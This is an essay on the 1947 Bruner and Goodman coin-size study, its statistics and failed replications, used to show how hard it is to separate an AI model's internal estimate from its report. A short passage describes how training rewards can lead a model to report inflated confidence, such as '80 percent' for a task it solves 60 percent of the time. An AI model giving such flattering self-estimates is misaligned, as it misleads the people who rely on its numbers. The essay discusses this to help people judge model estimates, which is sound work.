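# The Bruner and Goodman coin-size experiment and what it teaches about trusting AI models' estimates

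## What an estimate can and cannot reveal

In 1947, the Harvard psychologists Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman published a coin-size experiment that tested whether valuing or needing a thing changes how large it looks. *Value and Need as Organizing Factors in Perception* concluded that it does, since children overestimated the size of coins and poor children did so more than rich ones. Later psychologists disputed the result and, more persistently, its interpretation. The dispute over interpretation bears on how much an answer can reveal about what produced it, which is also a problem for people who rely on numbers from AI models.

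A ten-year-old sat in front of a wooden box with a ground-glass screen at one end. A bulb inside the box threw a nearly round patch of light on the screen, and a knob adjusted the width of the patch from an eighth of an inch to two inches. The child held a coin in the palm of the left hand, six inches from the light, and turned the knob until the coin and the patch seemed the same size. The experimenters could measure the coin and the final patch of light, but they could not directly measure how large the coin looked to the child. *Cognition does not affect perception* (Firestone and Scholl, 2016) uses the word "percept" for this visual experience.

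Suppose a programmer asks a language model (a system that produces text, such as ChatGPT or Claude) how likely it is to fix a certain bug, and the model answers "80 percent". There is a true value here too, which the programmer could approximate by having the model attempt the fix a hundred times and counting the successes. The model's calculations may also contain a quantity that tracks how hard the bug is to fix. A child who looks at a coin presumably sees it at some size, but it is an open question in each case whether a model holds any definite value before it answers.

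The internal estimate is the value a person or model holds before answering, and the report is the answer others can observe. For a child looking at a coin, the internal estimate is the size the child perceives (the percept).

### One report, many explanations

The relation between these quantities fits on one line:

R = T + I + S

In the equation R = T + I + S, R is the report, T is the true value, I is the error in the internal estimate (the internal estimate minus T), and S is the shift made in reporting (R minus the internal estimate). The equation holds by definition, so it is not a theory of vision. It does show that an experimenter who knows only R and T can calculate the sum I + S, but not I or S separately.

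In a hypothetical example, a child sets the circle of light to 28 millimeters to match a coin 24 millimeters across. The total error is 4 millimeters, and any of the following would produce it.

| What happened | Internal estimate (mm) | I | S | Report (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child saw the coin too large and matched it faithfully | 28 | +4 | 0 | 28 |
| The child saw the coin correctly and turned the knob too far | 24 | 0 | +4 | 28 |
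| The child did some of each | 26 | +2 | +2 | 28 |
| The child saw the coin much too large and held back | 30 | +6 | −2 | 28 |

More children would not help. A thousand of them would fix the average of I + S more precisely and leave the split between the two exactly as uncertain as before. Nor does it help to compare groups. Rich and poor children look at the same coins, so T drops out, and the difference between their reports equals the difference in I plus the difference in S. A perfectly reliable gap between the groups could therefore arise even if both saw the coins alike. (There is a wrinkle in matching tasks: the child also sees the circle of light, and an error that enlarged coin and circle equally would cancel out. I has to stand for error specific to the coin.)

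The same goes for the programmer. If the model would succeed 60 times in a hundred, an answer of 80 percent might come from an internal estimate of 80, or from an internal estimate of 60 and a tendency to give confident answers. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the internal estimate is correct, because an I of −10 and an S of +10 cancel out.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions on noisy evidence, cannot by itself separate what people see from what they say. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* explains, it splits performance into discriminability, or how well the evidence separates two states of the world, and response bias, or how cautiously the decision maker sets the threshold for an answer. But a change in perception can also change the measure of response bias, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) showed in *Signal detection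 measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers who sorted lines of 5 and 7 centimeters into "short" and "long". The lines had the tails of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make a line look longer when they point outward and shorter when they point inward. In the simulation, the illusion affected only perceived length, and the rule for answering stayed the same. The effect still appeared in the measure of bias, while the measure of discriminability did not change.

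Some arithmetic with their line lengths and their noise (a standard deviation of 1.2 centimeters) shows why. An unbiased observer who calls a line long if it seems longer than 6 centimeters will say "long" to about 80 percent of the long lines and 20 percent of the short ones. If every line looks 0.6 centimeters longer than it is, the figures rise to 91 and 37 percent. They rise by the same amount if every line looks its true length but the observer says "long" to anything that seems longer than 5.4 centimeters. Discriminability, which is the distance between the two rates in standard deviations, is 1.67 in all three cases. The response rates therefore can't distinguish a change in how long the lines look from a change in the observer's cutoff. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a change in conditions that should move S but not I, or a separate reading of the internal estimate.

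### Names for the errors

From here on, response bias (S) means any shift in the report without a matching shift in the internal estimate, whatever its cause. This is narrower than the usage in signal detection theory, where Witt and colleagues complain that researchers often treat a statistic that reflects every kind of bias as a sign of the subject's strategy. Motivated distortion is an error in the internal estimate that comes from what the estimator wants or values. It is only part of I, since people also misjudge sizes for reasons unrelated to what they want or value.

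Demand characteristics, a term from the psychiatrist Martin Orne, are cues that show a subject which answer the experimenter expects. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), Orne described how far people will go for an experimenter. Acquaintances who had agreed to do a favor typically asked why when told to do five push-ups, while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. In informal trials with three or four subjects to a group, Orne's team gave each person some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to a sheet, and waited for them to quit. After five and a half hours the subjects were still working, and the experimenter gave up. Orne inferred that subjects want the study to succeed, so they look for its purpose and answer in ways that support it, largely without being aware of doing so. S therefore need not involve lying. It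 can also have the opposite sign from the one the experimenter hopes for, because subjects who see the purpose too clearly may lean the other way to be fair.

A case from vision research shows how the effect of such cues can be mistaken for a change in perception. Psychologists had reported that people who hold a wide rod across the body see a doorway-like gap as narrower. Firestone (2019), in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, recounts telling subjects, falsely, that the rod was there to help them keep their balance. The effect on their judgments of width then disappeared. The false explanation changed what subjects could guess about the purpose of the experiment, but it is hard to see why it should have changed how the gap looked.

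Prompts can give a model cues of this kind. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) showed two Claude models pairs of lines, discs and gray patches, told them falsely that one side was slightly larger or lighter, and asked which side looked larger or lighter. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked a side on control images, which contained no illusion, it picked the one named in the false statement about 84 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its step-by-step reasoning off, tended to pick the opposite side, apparently because of the words "even so" in the question.

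A confound is a difference between conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. Because of confounds, an experimenter can correctly place an error in I rather than S and still be wrong about its cause. Firestone gives the example of an experiment in which people searched more efficiently for animals among man-made objects, and the reverse, as if knowledge of categories had sped up vision. The same researchers later found that their animals had curvier shapes than their objects, which was enough to explain the advantage. People may really have seen faster, but curvature would have been the reason.

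### The New Look

Bruner and Goodman complained that psychology had treated the perceiver as a passive recording instrument. They divided the influences on perception into "autochthonous" ones, which follow from the fixed properties of sense organs and nerves, and "behavioral" ones, such as learning, motives, social needs and attitudes. They held that what a person sees is a compromise between the two. The New Look, a postwar movement in psychology, took up this idea, and its central claim was that needs and values shape perception itself. Firestone and Scholl credit the coin study with starting the movement. Others soon reported that hunger biased what people saw in ambiguous pictures, and that knowing an object's usual color affected the color they perceived. In the equation's terms, the New Look was a theory about I, but a knob setting measures R. The movement had faded by the 1970s, largely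 because its critics kept finding other explanations for the reports.

### How training shapes a model's answers

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often many billions of them. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and an automatic procedure then adjusts the values slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. If someone asks it at this stage for the height of a mountain, it produces the sort of number that tends to follow such a question in writing, which is often right because people often write down true things.

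When the text is wrong or lopsided, the model's estimates can be too. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a 2025 paper on how language models reinforce bias, traces many biases in models to their training data. An error of this kind may come entirely from I, without any want or need being involved.

Post-training follows this first stage and shapes how the model answers. Developers show the model examples of good replies. Then they have it write its own replies, which people, other models or automatic checks score. They adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score usually depends only on the reply. Suppose that raters prefer "80 percent" to "60 percent" because it sounds capable. Training will make "80 percent" more likely, either by changing whatever the model computes about the task's difficulty or by changing only the step that turns that computation into a number.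 The raters see the same reply in both cases, so they give it the same score.

Models differ most from the children in the feedback they have received. Bruner and Goodman gave the children no hint of how close their matches were. If they had spent weeks beforehand rewarding particular knob settings, nobody would have taken the settings as a record of vision. Developers reward a model for particular answers many times before it reaches users. This can help, since scoring replies for accuracy pushes the sum I + S toward zero, but the score still depends on the sum and not on I or S separately.

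The boundary between the internal estimate and the report is also less clear in a model. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tests models that take images as well as text on a drawing that leads people to misjudge where a line would arrive if it continued. The models encode the line's direction accurately but report the same wrong target as people do, and the bias enters in the late layers that deal with language. Whether the error belongs to I or S depends on what counts as the internal estimate. If it is the line's direction, the error comes afterward, in S. If it is the predicted target, the late layers may be where the model first forms that estimate, which would put the error in I. A person's percept provides a natural boundary, at least in principle, but for a model researchers have to choose one and justify their choice.

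### Estimates about the world and estimates about the model

Some of a model's estimates are about the world, such as the length of a line, the population of a town, or the chance of rain. Others are self-estimates, which are about the model itself, such as its chance of solving a task. For an estimate about the world, T lies outside the model, and an investigator can usually look it up or wait for it. For a self-estimate, T is a fact about the model's own behavior, so the investigator has to run the model to find it. The investigator can repeat the run as often as they like, which is rarely possible with a person. However, a model that gives itself a low chance of success may give up early and so help make its estimate true.

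Some self-estimates have no agreed T. *Species of Mind* (2025) asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek to rate themselves on aspects of artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined level of broad, humanlike ability. Until there is an independent scale for those aspects, nobody can compute even the sum I + S, and the ratings can only be treated as reports.

A small change in the question can change T, so estimates about the world need care here too. Watanabe showed the Claude models the same illusion pictures with different questions. When asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, the models gave the illusory answer in at most 13 percent of cases. When asked how the picture looks, immediately after being told the true answer, they gave it in 71 to 89 percent. The second question was about appearance, so those answers were not errors about length. The models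 may have something like the illusion, or they may have learned how people describe such pictures, and Watanabe concedes that the data cannot separate the two. For five of the 25 figures, the models gave the illusory answer even to control drawings without the features that cause the illusion, which favors learned description, at least for those figures.

### What the comparison assumes

Searches up to December 2026 found no AI paper that cites Bruner and Goodman. The closest link in the AI literature seems to be that Watanabe cites Firestone and Scholl. The comparison between coin settings and model estimates is therefore new and cannot rely on earlier AI papers for support. It concerns method alone. Both cases must have a true value, a report, and something in between that the report may misstate, but the model need not see, want or need anything.

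Agate (2026) draws the same limit in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, which tested a model called LLaVA on the Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing that people can see as a cube from above or from below. When asked what was in the image, LLaVA produced 40 captions that committed to neither view. When asked which of the two views it was, LLaVA chose one, and its choices split almost evenly. Agate treats this as a measurable gap between two reports on one picture, and explicitly does not claim that LLaVA experiences seeing the cube either way.

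The word "motivated" needs the most caution. Even with the children, Bruner and Goodman only inferred need; they considered it a reasonable assumption that poor children needed money more than rich ones did. Calling a model's estimate motivated assumes much more. The model would need to have something that works like a preference about the matter, its internal estimate would have to be wrong, and the preference would have to have caused the error. Skewed training text, or training that rewards a certain way of speaking, can produce the same number. Motivated distortion in a model is therefore a hypothesis, and a high self-estimate is not by itself evidence for it.

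## The 1947 coin experiment

Bruner and Goodman tested three hypotheses. The first was that the more social value an object has, the more "behavioral" influences such as motives and learning can affect how people see it. One result is accentuation, meaning that the object looks more vivid or larger. Second, they expected the effect to be stronger when a person needs the object more. The third hypothesis was that "equivocality", or ambiguity in what a person sees, gives motives more influence, but only to the extent that it weakens the fixed sensory influences on perception without also weakening the motives. For coins, the first two hypotheses predict that children will make them too large, especially the valuable ones, and that poor children will do this more than rich ones. The third doesn't give as definite a prediction.

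### Procedure

The subjects were 30 ten-year-olds of normal intelligence. Ten came from a progressive school in the Boston area that served prosperous business and professional families, and ten came from a settlement house (a charitable neighborhood center) in one of the city's slums. These 20 children judged coins. The other ten, the control group, judged medium gray cardboard discs the same sizes as the coins, and nobody mentioned money to them. The experimenter sat behind the table that held the light box, told each child the task was a game, and let the child try making the circle of light as large and as small as it would go.

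The children in the coin group first set the circle from memory to the size of a penny, a nickel, a dime, a quarter and a half dollar, then went through the coins again in reverse order. They matched each coin twice each time, once starting with the circle wide open and once with it closed. That made four settings for each coin and 20 in all. The children then repeated the whole sequence with the coins in their hands, taking as long as they liked.

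Direction and starting position both had statistically significant effects on the settings, according to a footnote, and averaging over them kept these errors out of the main comparisons. The control group's procedure is less clear. Bruner and Goodman call it identical, but Arstila, in *Desires, magnitudes, and orectic penetration*, thinks the controls made settings only with the discs in view. That seems likely, since a child has no remembered size for a gray disc. If so, the coin children had made 20 practice settings before they reached the part of the experiment where the controls started.

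### Results

Bruner and Goodman presented most of their results as curves. McCurdy (1956), in *Coin Perception Studies and the Concept of Schemata*, converted their percentages into millimeters. Converting the millimeters back to percentages gives the average errors of the 20 children who judged coins.

| Coin | True diameter (mm) | Overestimate, coin in view | Overestimate, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
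| Penny | 19.0 | 16% | 7% |
| Nickel | 21.2 | 24% | 20% |
| Dime | 17.8 | 29% | 12% |
| Quarter | 24.1 | 37% | 32% |
| Half dollar | 30.5 | 30% | 36% |

With the coins in view, the error rose with value up to the quarter, then fell for the half dollar. The controls were nearly accurate, with estimates about 5 percent too small for the penny-sized disc (Arstila) and 1 percent too small for the dime-sized disc (Stokes 2011, *Perceiving and desiring*). Bruner and Goodman used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them. The difference between coins and discs and the effect of coin value both had P-values below .01, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in a hundred.

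The poor children made larger errors than the rich children. With the coins in view, the poor children overestimated the sizes by 23 to 50 percent, depending on the coin, and the rich children by 10 to 23 percent, according to Arstila's report from the original curves. This difference also had a P-value below .01. The gap between the groups widened as the coins became more valuable (P between .05 and .01), so Bruner and Goodman also hypothesized that need exaggerates the perceived size of the most valuable objects most.

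To compare rich and poor children, Bruner and Goodman divided the same 20 children, and the same settings, into two groups of ten. Some summaries make this sound like a second experiment. Stokes, for instance, uses Bruner and Goodman's phrase "second experimental variation" and says the task was the same "except only real coins were used". Because the two main findings come from the same children and settings, they are not independent. Anything odd about the poor group would have enlarged both the gap between coins and discs and the gap between poor and rich.

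Memory affected the two groups differently. From memory, the rich children were more accurate for coins worth less than a quarter but much less accurate for the half dollar, whose size they overestimated by 17.4 percent with the coin in view and 34.7 percent from memory. The poor children's settings were closer to the true sizes from memory. Since the two groups were equal in number, the averages in the table imply that the poor children overestimated the half dollar by about 42 percent with the coin in view and 37 percent from memory. The gap between rich and poor for that coin was therefore about 24 percentage points in view and about 2 from memory.

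Arstila puts the average gap between the groups, over all the coins, at 5.5 percentage points with the coins in view and 19.7 from memory, and argues that the difference between the groups came largely from the memory task. The two figures seem to have been swapped. If the poor group's errors with the coins in view ranged from 23 to 50 percent and the rich group's from 10 to 23, the average gap in that task cannot have been as small as 5.5 points.

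### Coins, discs and two groups of children

Besides being worth more than a gray cardboard disc, a quarter is heavier and shinier, it has a design stamped on it, and the child has handled others like it. Arstila mentions a later experiment in which people estimated the sizes of plain discs differently from those of discs with a sign on them, even a neutral sign. A similar effect might explain why the children made every coin too large, but it would not explain why the error grew from the penny to the quarter, because all the coins have designs.

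Arstila offers an explanation for that growth that involves number rather than desire. People seem to process different kinds of magnitude together, so that one interferes with another. For example, they take longer to decide which of the words "two" and "nine" stands for the larger number if "nine" is printed in smaller type. A child might likewise overestimate the size of a 25-cent coin because 25 is a large number. But Arstila also says that these effects amount to a few percentage points. The children's average error grew by about 21 points between the penny and the quarter, so number could explain part of the growth but hardly all of it.

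A more serious problem for the claim about need is that the rich and poor groups judged no discs. Perhaps the poor children would have made any round object too large, cardboard included. To find out, the experimenters needed both groups to judge both kinds of object, so that they could calculate

(poor coins − rich coins) − (poor discs − rich discs),

where each term is a group's average error. If need for money enlarges coins, the result should be positive. If the poor children simply set the light wider, it should be close to zero. The 1947 data supply only the first bracket. The ten controls cannot supply the second, since Bruner and Goodman do not give their social background and do not divide them.

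The widening gap solves this problem only if a general habit of turning the knob too far adds a fixed percentage to every estimate, affecting a penny as much as a quarter. The poor group's errors ran from 23 to 50 percent and the rich group's from 10 to 23, so the poor children's errors were a little more than twice as large at both ends of the range. Any difference between the groups that multiplied whatever error the coins produced, such as less care in the final adjustment, would also have made the gap widen with value.

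Bruner and Goodman also only assumed that the poor children had the greater need for money. They did not report asking the children how much money they had or how much they wanted it, and McCurdy notes that the experimenters apparently did nothing to arouse a desire for money, such as promising a reward. Since every rich child came from one school and every poor child from one settlement house, any other difference between the two places is a confound. For instance, the school's pupils may have been more used to tests or to visitors from a university.

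The rich children had probably also handled more coins. It is hard to guess how familiarity would affect the settings, but the best evidence comes from the decimalization of Irish money. *Coin Value and Perceived Size* (Smith, Fuller and Forrest, 1975) reports size estimates collected from 478 people at three times. People underestimated a newly introduced coin at first and overestimated it later, while they always overestimated the familiar ones. If children react in the same way, unfamiliarity should have made the poor group's errors smaller. That counts against this confound, though a brand-new coin is much stranger than a half dollar that a child has seldom held.

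### The dime

Value and size mostly rise together in American coins. From the penny to the nickel, quarter and half dollar, each coin is worth more and is wider than the one before. An error that grows along this series could therefore come from value or from size. The dime is the exception, because it is worth twice as much as a nickel and ten times as much as a penny but is smaller than both. If the percentage error depends on value, the dime's should fall between the nickel's and the quarter's, but if it grows with size, the dime's should be the lowest.

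With the coins in view, the 20 children overestimated the dime's size by an average of 29 percent, compared with 24 percent for the nickel and 16 percent for the penny. This is the best evidence in the 1947 data for an effect of value, since the dime is worth the most of the three. The difference between the dime and the nickel is weak evidence, though. A given error in millimeters is a larger percentage of a smaller coin, and the children's errors in millimeters were practically equal for these two coins, whether Bruner and Goodman meant diameter or area by "size". The difference between the dime and the penny is stronger evidence because the dime had the larger error in both millimeters and percent.

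The average also hides a difference between the groups. The rich children's curve dipped at the dime, so the high average must have come from the poor children. The poor children's curve dipped there only when they judged from memory. In the average of both groups from memory, the dime fell to 12 percent, well below the nickel's 20 but still above the penny's 7. Bruner and Goodman add that every curve they had plotted for adults, from more than two thousand judgments, showed the same dip. The dime best separates value from size, and its results clearly point to value only for the poor children when they weren't judging from memory. Elsewhere, the error seems to depend partly on a coin's value and partly on its size.

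Bruner and Goodman called the dip problematic and suggested it might come from the mismatch between the dime's size and its value, or from some feature of the coin itself. In a footnote they invited smokers to guess whether a dime would cover the hump of the camel on a pack of Camel cigarettes, with the two held six inches apart. The dime seems too small but more than covers the hump. This fits their theory poorly, because it suggests that people think of a dime as smaller than it is, when its value should make it look larger.

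The order of the trials makes the dime result harder to interpret. McCurdy noticed that the experimenters presented the coins in order of value, rather than shuffled or in order of size, and left it open whether this had shifted the dime's place in the series. It may have, because the dime always came after a larger coin (the nickel on the way up, the quarter on the way down), while the nickel always came after a smaller one (the penny on the way up, the dime on the way down). If each setting pulls the next one toward itself, the dime will come out too large and the nickel too small, and running the series in both directions will not cancel the error. If children instead exaggerate the contrast with the previous coin, the same order will produce a dip at the dime.

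The discs are a partial check. If the controls judged them in the same order, any strong influence of one trial on the next should have affected their settings too, and they set the dime-sized disc almost correctly. That influence could still be stronger with coins, whose names and sizes children already know. Children also learn that value matters in the task when they judge the coins in ascending and descending order of value. A random order would have avoided both problems.

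### How strong the statistics are

Bruner and Goodman report P-values but not how much the children within each group differed, which makes the P-values hard to assess. Each group's average for a coin came from 40 settings by only ten children, and one child's four settings are likely to resemble each other.

Suppose the children's typical errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each group, and each child is perfectly consistent. The difference between two groups of ten then has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 20 points is a little more than twice its standard error. That would be suggestive but far from overwhelming evidence. Each group made 200 settings with the coins in view, and an analyst who treated all of these as independent would get a standard error of 2 points and conclude that the gap was ten times its standard error. Bruner and Goodman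 mention analyzing the deviations of "individual judgments" and refer readers to an earlier paper for the technique, so it is unclear how they allowed for repeated settings by the same child.

They also give no results for individual children. Nearly every poor child may have made larger errors than nearly every rich one, or three or four poor children may have turned the knob very far and raised the average. McCurdy thought any strong case for effects of need would require careful analysis of individuals, since averages can hide what each person is doing.

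Bruner and Goodman do not say who ran the sessions, whether the same person tested all three groups, or whether that person knew the hypotheses. The experimenter could tell a coin from a disc, and could probably tell a pupil of the progressive school from a child at the settlement house. An experimenter who expects large settings may encourage them without meaning to, which would produce response bias. Bruner and Goodman also do not report how they chose the 30 children, or whether anyone asked the children afterward what they thought the game was about.

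### Explanations made after the results

The fall at the half dollar did not fit the first hypothesis, under which the most valuable coin should have had the largest error. Bruner and Goodman suggested, as "the sheerest guess", that a half dollar is almost too valuable to seem real to a ten-year-old. They thought a simple sensory cause was more likely, but noted that curves for adults showed no such fall.

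Bruner and Goodman's own memory results count against the guess. If a half dollar seems unreal to a child holding one, it should hardly seem more real to a child only thinking of one. Yet the fall disappeared when the children judged from memory. The half dollar had the largest average error of the five coins, and the rich children's error for it doubled.

The fall may not need a psychological explanation. According to McCurdy's figures, the children set the quarter an average of 8.9 millimeters too wide and the half dollar 9.0 millimeters too wide, if "size" means diameter. If it means area, they set both about 4.1 millimeters too wide. Either way, they added about the same width to both coins, which is a smaller percentage of the larger coin. The error in millimeters didn't fall from the quarter to the half dollar, but it stopped growing after rising from the penny to the quarter, and that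 still needs an explanation.

Bruner and Goodman explained the opposite effects of memory on rich and poor children by differences in fantasy. A colleague, Oeser, had told them about asking children in Dundee, Scotland, what they wanted to be when they grew up. Children of employed parents gave answers such as cowboy or film star, while children of the unemployed named the humble jobs common in their class. Bruner and Goodman concluded that poverty weakens fantasy. On this account, a poor child imagining a coin would lack the stimulus of a real one, while a rich child's imagination would be free to enlarge it.

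Bruner and Goodman said that this guess needed further research, and it fits only some of their data. A lively imagination should have enlarged the rich children's pennies, nickels and dimes too, but the children set those coins closer to their true sizes when they worked from memory. The coin study also didn't measure fantasy, so the explanation rests on an anecdote about other children in another country.

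The third hypothesis could not have helped Bruner and Goodman choose between explanations, because it allows errors to grow or shrink when children work from memory. Larger errors would mean that ambiguity had weakened the influence of the senses, and smaller ones that it had weakened the influence of motives too. Bruner and Goodman also assumed that remembering a coin is more ambiguous than seeing it, which they admitted was "open to serious question". *The Critical Trigger for Cognitive Penetration* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with adults that give some support to the simpler prediction that value matters more once the coin is out of sight, but the poor children of 1947 showed the opposite pattern. Every child in the coin groups worked from memory first and then with the coins in view, so the change between rounds could also reflect practice, boredom or a wish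 to stay consistent with the earlier settings.

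## Repeating the comparison of rich and poor children

Later psychologists could separately check two findings from 1947: poor children made larger errors than rich ones, and overestimation rose from the penny to the quarter on average across all the children. Later tests did not confirm the difference between rich and poor children. They partly confirmed the rise, though its cause remained in dispute.

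### Rich and poor children again

Launor Carter and Kermit Schooler published the first major repetition, *Value, Need, and Other Factors in Perception*, in 1949. They tested 48 children of about the same age as those in the original study. The children judged the sizes of coins from memory, coins in view and cardboard discs. Each task had 48 children, so apparently the same children did all three, whereas Bruner and Goodman gave the discs to a separate control group.

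Arstila reports that Carter and Schooler found no difference between rich and poor children that depended on the value of the coins. They also found that the poor children made larger errors from memory than with the coins in view. In Bruner and Goodman's 1947 experiment, the poor children had been more accurate from memory.

If half of the 48 children in their sample were poor, and individual children varied by the 20 percentage points assumed earlier for the 1947 groups, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 6 points, compared with 9 in the original. A true gap of 20 points, roughly the 1947 gap with the coins in view, would be more than three times the standard error, so chance variation would seldom obscure it.

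Donald Dorfman and Robert Zajonc compared rich and poor children again in 1963, in a study that also varied sound and background brightness. They too found that the difference between the groups did not grow with the value of the coins. But the poor children overestimated the size of everything more than the rich children did, including objects that were not coins.

The 1947 experiment lacked this comparison with other objects. If poor children overestimate the size of discs as well as coins, a need for money is a weak explanation.

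In 1968 Rosenthal reported that rich children overestimated the coins more than poor children did, the opposite of the original result. Poor children's greater need for money cannot explain this finding.

One repetition found the gap and three did not, but the three are not equally good tests. According to Arstila, subjects in both Rosenthal's study and Dorfman and Zajonc's made their estimates when the object was no longer there. This is roughly the condition in which Bruner and Goodman had found little difference between rich and poor children. In their data, the gap was large with the coins in view and small from memory (for the half dollar, about 24 points against 2). The match is not exact, because a child can't remember a disc without having seen it, so Dorfman and Zajonc presumably showed each object first and then took it away. Even so, Carter and Schooler's experiment contradicts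 the original most directly, since their children had the coins in front of them.

Arstila weighs the evidence differently, using two arguments that rely on averages for 1947 that appear to be swapped (5.5 points with the coins in view and 19.7 from memory). The first is that Carter and Schooler's conflicting memory result is especially damaging because most of the original gap came from memory. If the figures are exchanged, most of the gap came from estimates made with the coins in view, which a conflicting memory result does not challenge. The second is that the remaining 5.5 points prove nothing because poor children overestimate all objects more. That might be a fair reply to a gap of 5.5 points, but whether a general tendency could produce a gap of nearly 20 depends on how large the tendency is with the object in view, which a study of absent objects does not measure.

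Arstila's conclusion still holds after the correction, but on narrower grounds. Nobody seems to have reproduced a gap between rich and poor children that was specific to coins, and the closest repetition, with more than twice as many children, did not find one. Molz also wrote in *Biased Judgements of Euro Coins' sizes* that nobody had convincingly replicated the result.

In *Some Determinants of Apparent Size* (1953), Bruner and John Rodrigues conceded that social class is an unreliable guide to how much a person needs money, and asked readers to put more trust in experiments that gave an object value in the laboratory. McCurdy observed that this left the startling results of 1947 without any specific explanation. It also made the failed repetitions less damaging to the theory. If poor children do not reliably need money more than rich ones, finding no gap between their estimates is only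 weak evidence that need doesn't affect perception. By the same reasoning, the original gap was never good evidence that it does.

### Diameter or area

Comparing the original errors with later ones requires knowing what Bruner and Goodman meant by "size". They reported errors as percentages of a coin's size and never said whether this was its diameter or its area. Let D be the true diameter and p the overestimate as a fraction. The child's circle of light then had a diameter of

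D × (1 + p) if size means diameter, or
D × √(1 + p) if size means area,

because area grows with the square of the diameter. The children overestimated the 24.1-millimeter quarter by 37 percent. That makes the circle 24.1 × 1.37 = 33.0 millimeters across on the first reading, and 24.1 × √1.37 = 28.2 millimeters on the second. An excess of 37 percent in area is an excess of only 17 percent in diameter.

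McCurdy did this conversion for every coin and listed the results alongside those of the later studies. The settings below, in millimeters, were all made with the coins in view.

| Coin | True diameter | Bruner and Goodman, if diameter | Bruner and Goodman, if area | Bruner and Rodrigues | Carter and Schooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dime | 17.8 | 23.0 | 20.2 | – | 16.4 |
| Penny | 19.0 | 22.1 | 20.4 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
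| Nickel | 21.2 | 26.3 | 23.6 | 22.7 | 21.1 |
| Quarter | 24.1 | 33.0 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 25.6 |
| Half dollar | 30.5 | 39.5 | 34.6 | – | 33.5 |

McCurdy guessed that Bruner and Goodman's percentages referred to area, because they then agree better with other researchers' results. For the quarter, the difference from Bruner and Rodrigues's result is 0.2 millimeters if the percentages refer to area and 5 millimeters if they refer to diameter. This argument is a little circular, since whether the studies agree is part of the dispute. But Carter and Schooler apparently took the percentages to refer to diameter, and Bruner and Rodrigues did not object in their reply. Diameter would also have been the natural thing to record, because the knob changed the diameter of the light.

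But the diameter reading has some odd consequences. It implies that the average child matched a quarter held in the hand with a circle wider than a real half dollar. The two groups' largest errors, 50 and 23 percent, must both be for the quarter, because no smaller errors would average about 37 percent. The poor children's circles for the quarter would then have been about 36 millimeters wide, and the rich children's about 30. The children as a whole would also have set the dime nearly a millimeter wider than the penny, although it is more than a millimeter narrower. If "size" means area, the circles for the quarter were about 29.5 and 27 millimeters wide, and the dime stays just below the penny. Area seems the more likely meaning, but nothing in the original settles it.

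Reading Bruner and Goodman's percentages as errors in area rather than diameter cuts the gap between rich and poor children on the quarter from about 6.5 millimeters to 3, though the poor children's circles are still larger. It doesn't reconcile the original results with those of Carter and Schooler, whose children set the three smallest coins too small. Across all five coins, those 48 children's percentage errors averaged less than 1 percent. Bruner and Goodman's 20 children averaged 27 percent too large, or about 12.5 percent if that figure is converted from area to diameter.

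### The rise across the coins

Bruner and Rodrigues defended the effect of value by restating it. They claimed that overestimation rises more steeply across a series of coins than across metal or paper discs, and called this relative accentuation. The claim no longer depended on coins looking larger than they are. In their experiment, with 30 subjects, the errors in diameter were about 2 percent for the penny, 7 percent for the nickel and 16 percent for the quarter. They held that Carter and Schooler's data showed the same pattern, even though subjects had underestimated the size of some coins.

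Unlike the first claim, the restated claim can't be explained by a constant percentage error. If the apparatus or the wording of the instructions made people set every circle 10 percent too wide, coins would seem accentuated to an experimenter who hadn't measured discs, but the error would not rise more steeply for coins than for discs. Relative accentuation also lets researchers compare laboratories whose subjects differ in their overall error. From the penny to the quarter, the error in diameter rose by about 15 points for Bruner and Rodrigues and 11 for Carter and Schooler. For Bruner and Goodman it rose by 21 points on the diameter reading and 10 on the area reading. The studies' results differ much more on whether a penny looks too large than on how the error changes from one coin to the next.

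Carter and Schooler's results include discs, so they can be used to test the claim directly. The discs differed slightly in width from the coins (the dime's disc was 17.5 millimeters wide, for example), so each error below is a percentage of the object's own diameter.

| Coin | Error for the coin | Error for the disc | Coin minus disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dime | −8% | −5% | −3 |
| Penny | −5% | −4% | −1 |
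| Nickel | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Quarter | +6% | +1% | +5 |
| Half dollar | +10% | +4% | +6 |

The error rises by 18 points across the coins and by 9 points across the gray cardboard discs. Bruner and Rodrigues were therefore right that the coins had the steeper slope. But value cannot explain about half of the rise in the coins, because the same rise appears with the discs, which have no value.

The last column shows what remains for value to explain, and it is an awkward pattern for their theory. Even a penny is worth more than a piece of cardboard, yet the children did not set the penny or the nickel any larger than its disc. The dime is worth more than either, and they set it smaller than its disc, by a wider margin than the penny. Arranged by value, the differences run −1, 0, −3, +5, +6. Arranged by diameter, as in the table, they rise at every step. A coin-specific effect therefore seems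 to exist in these data, but it follows the size of the coins more closely than their value. (The dime's shortfall against its disc is only about half a millimeter, so it would be unwise to lean on that one figure.)

Bruner and Rodrigues's results for the penny, nickel and quarter cannot separate the effect of value from that of size, because each coin is both larger and more valuable than the last. Smith and colleagues found that in the Irish estimates, the amount by which people overestimated a coin depended on its value rather than its size. That result could still have several causes, including interference between number and size, the explanation Arstila prefers.

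### McCurdy's account of remembered sizes

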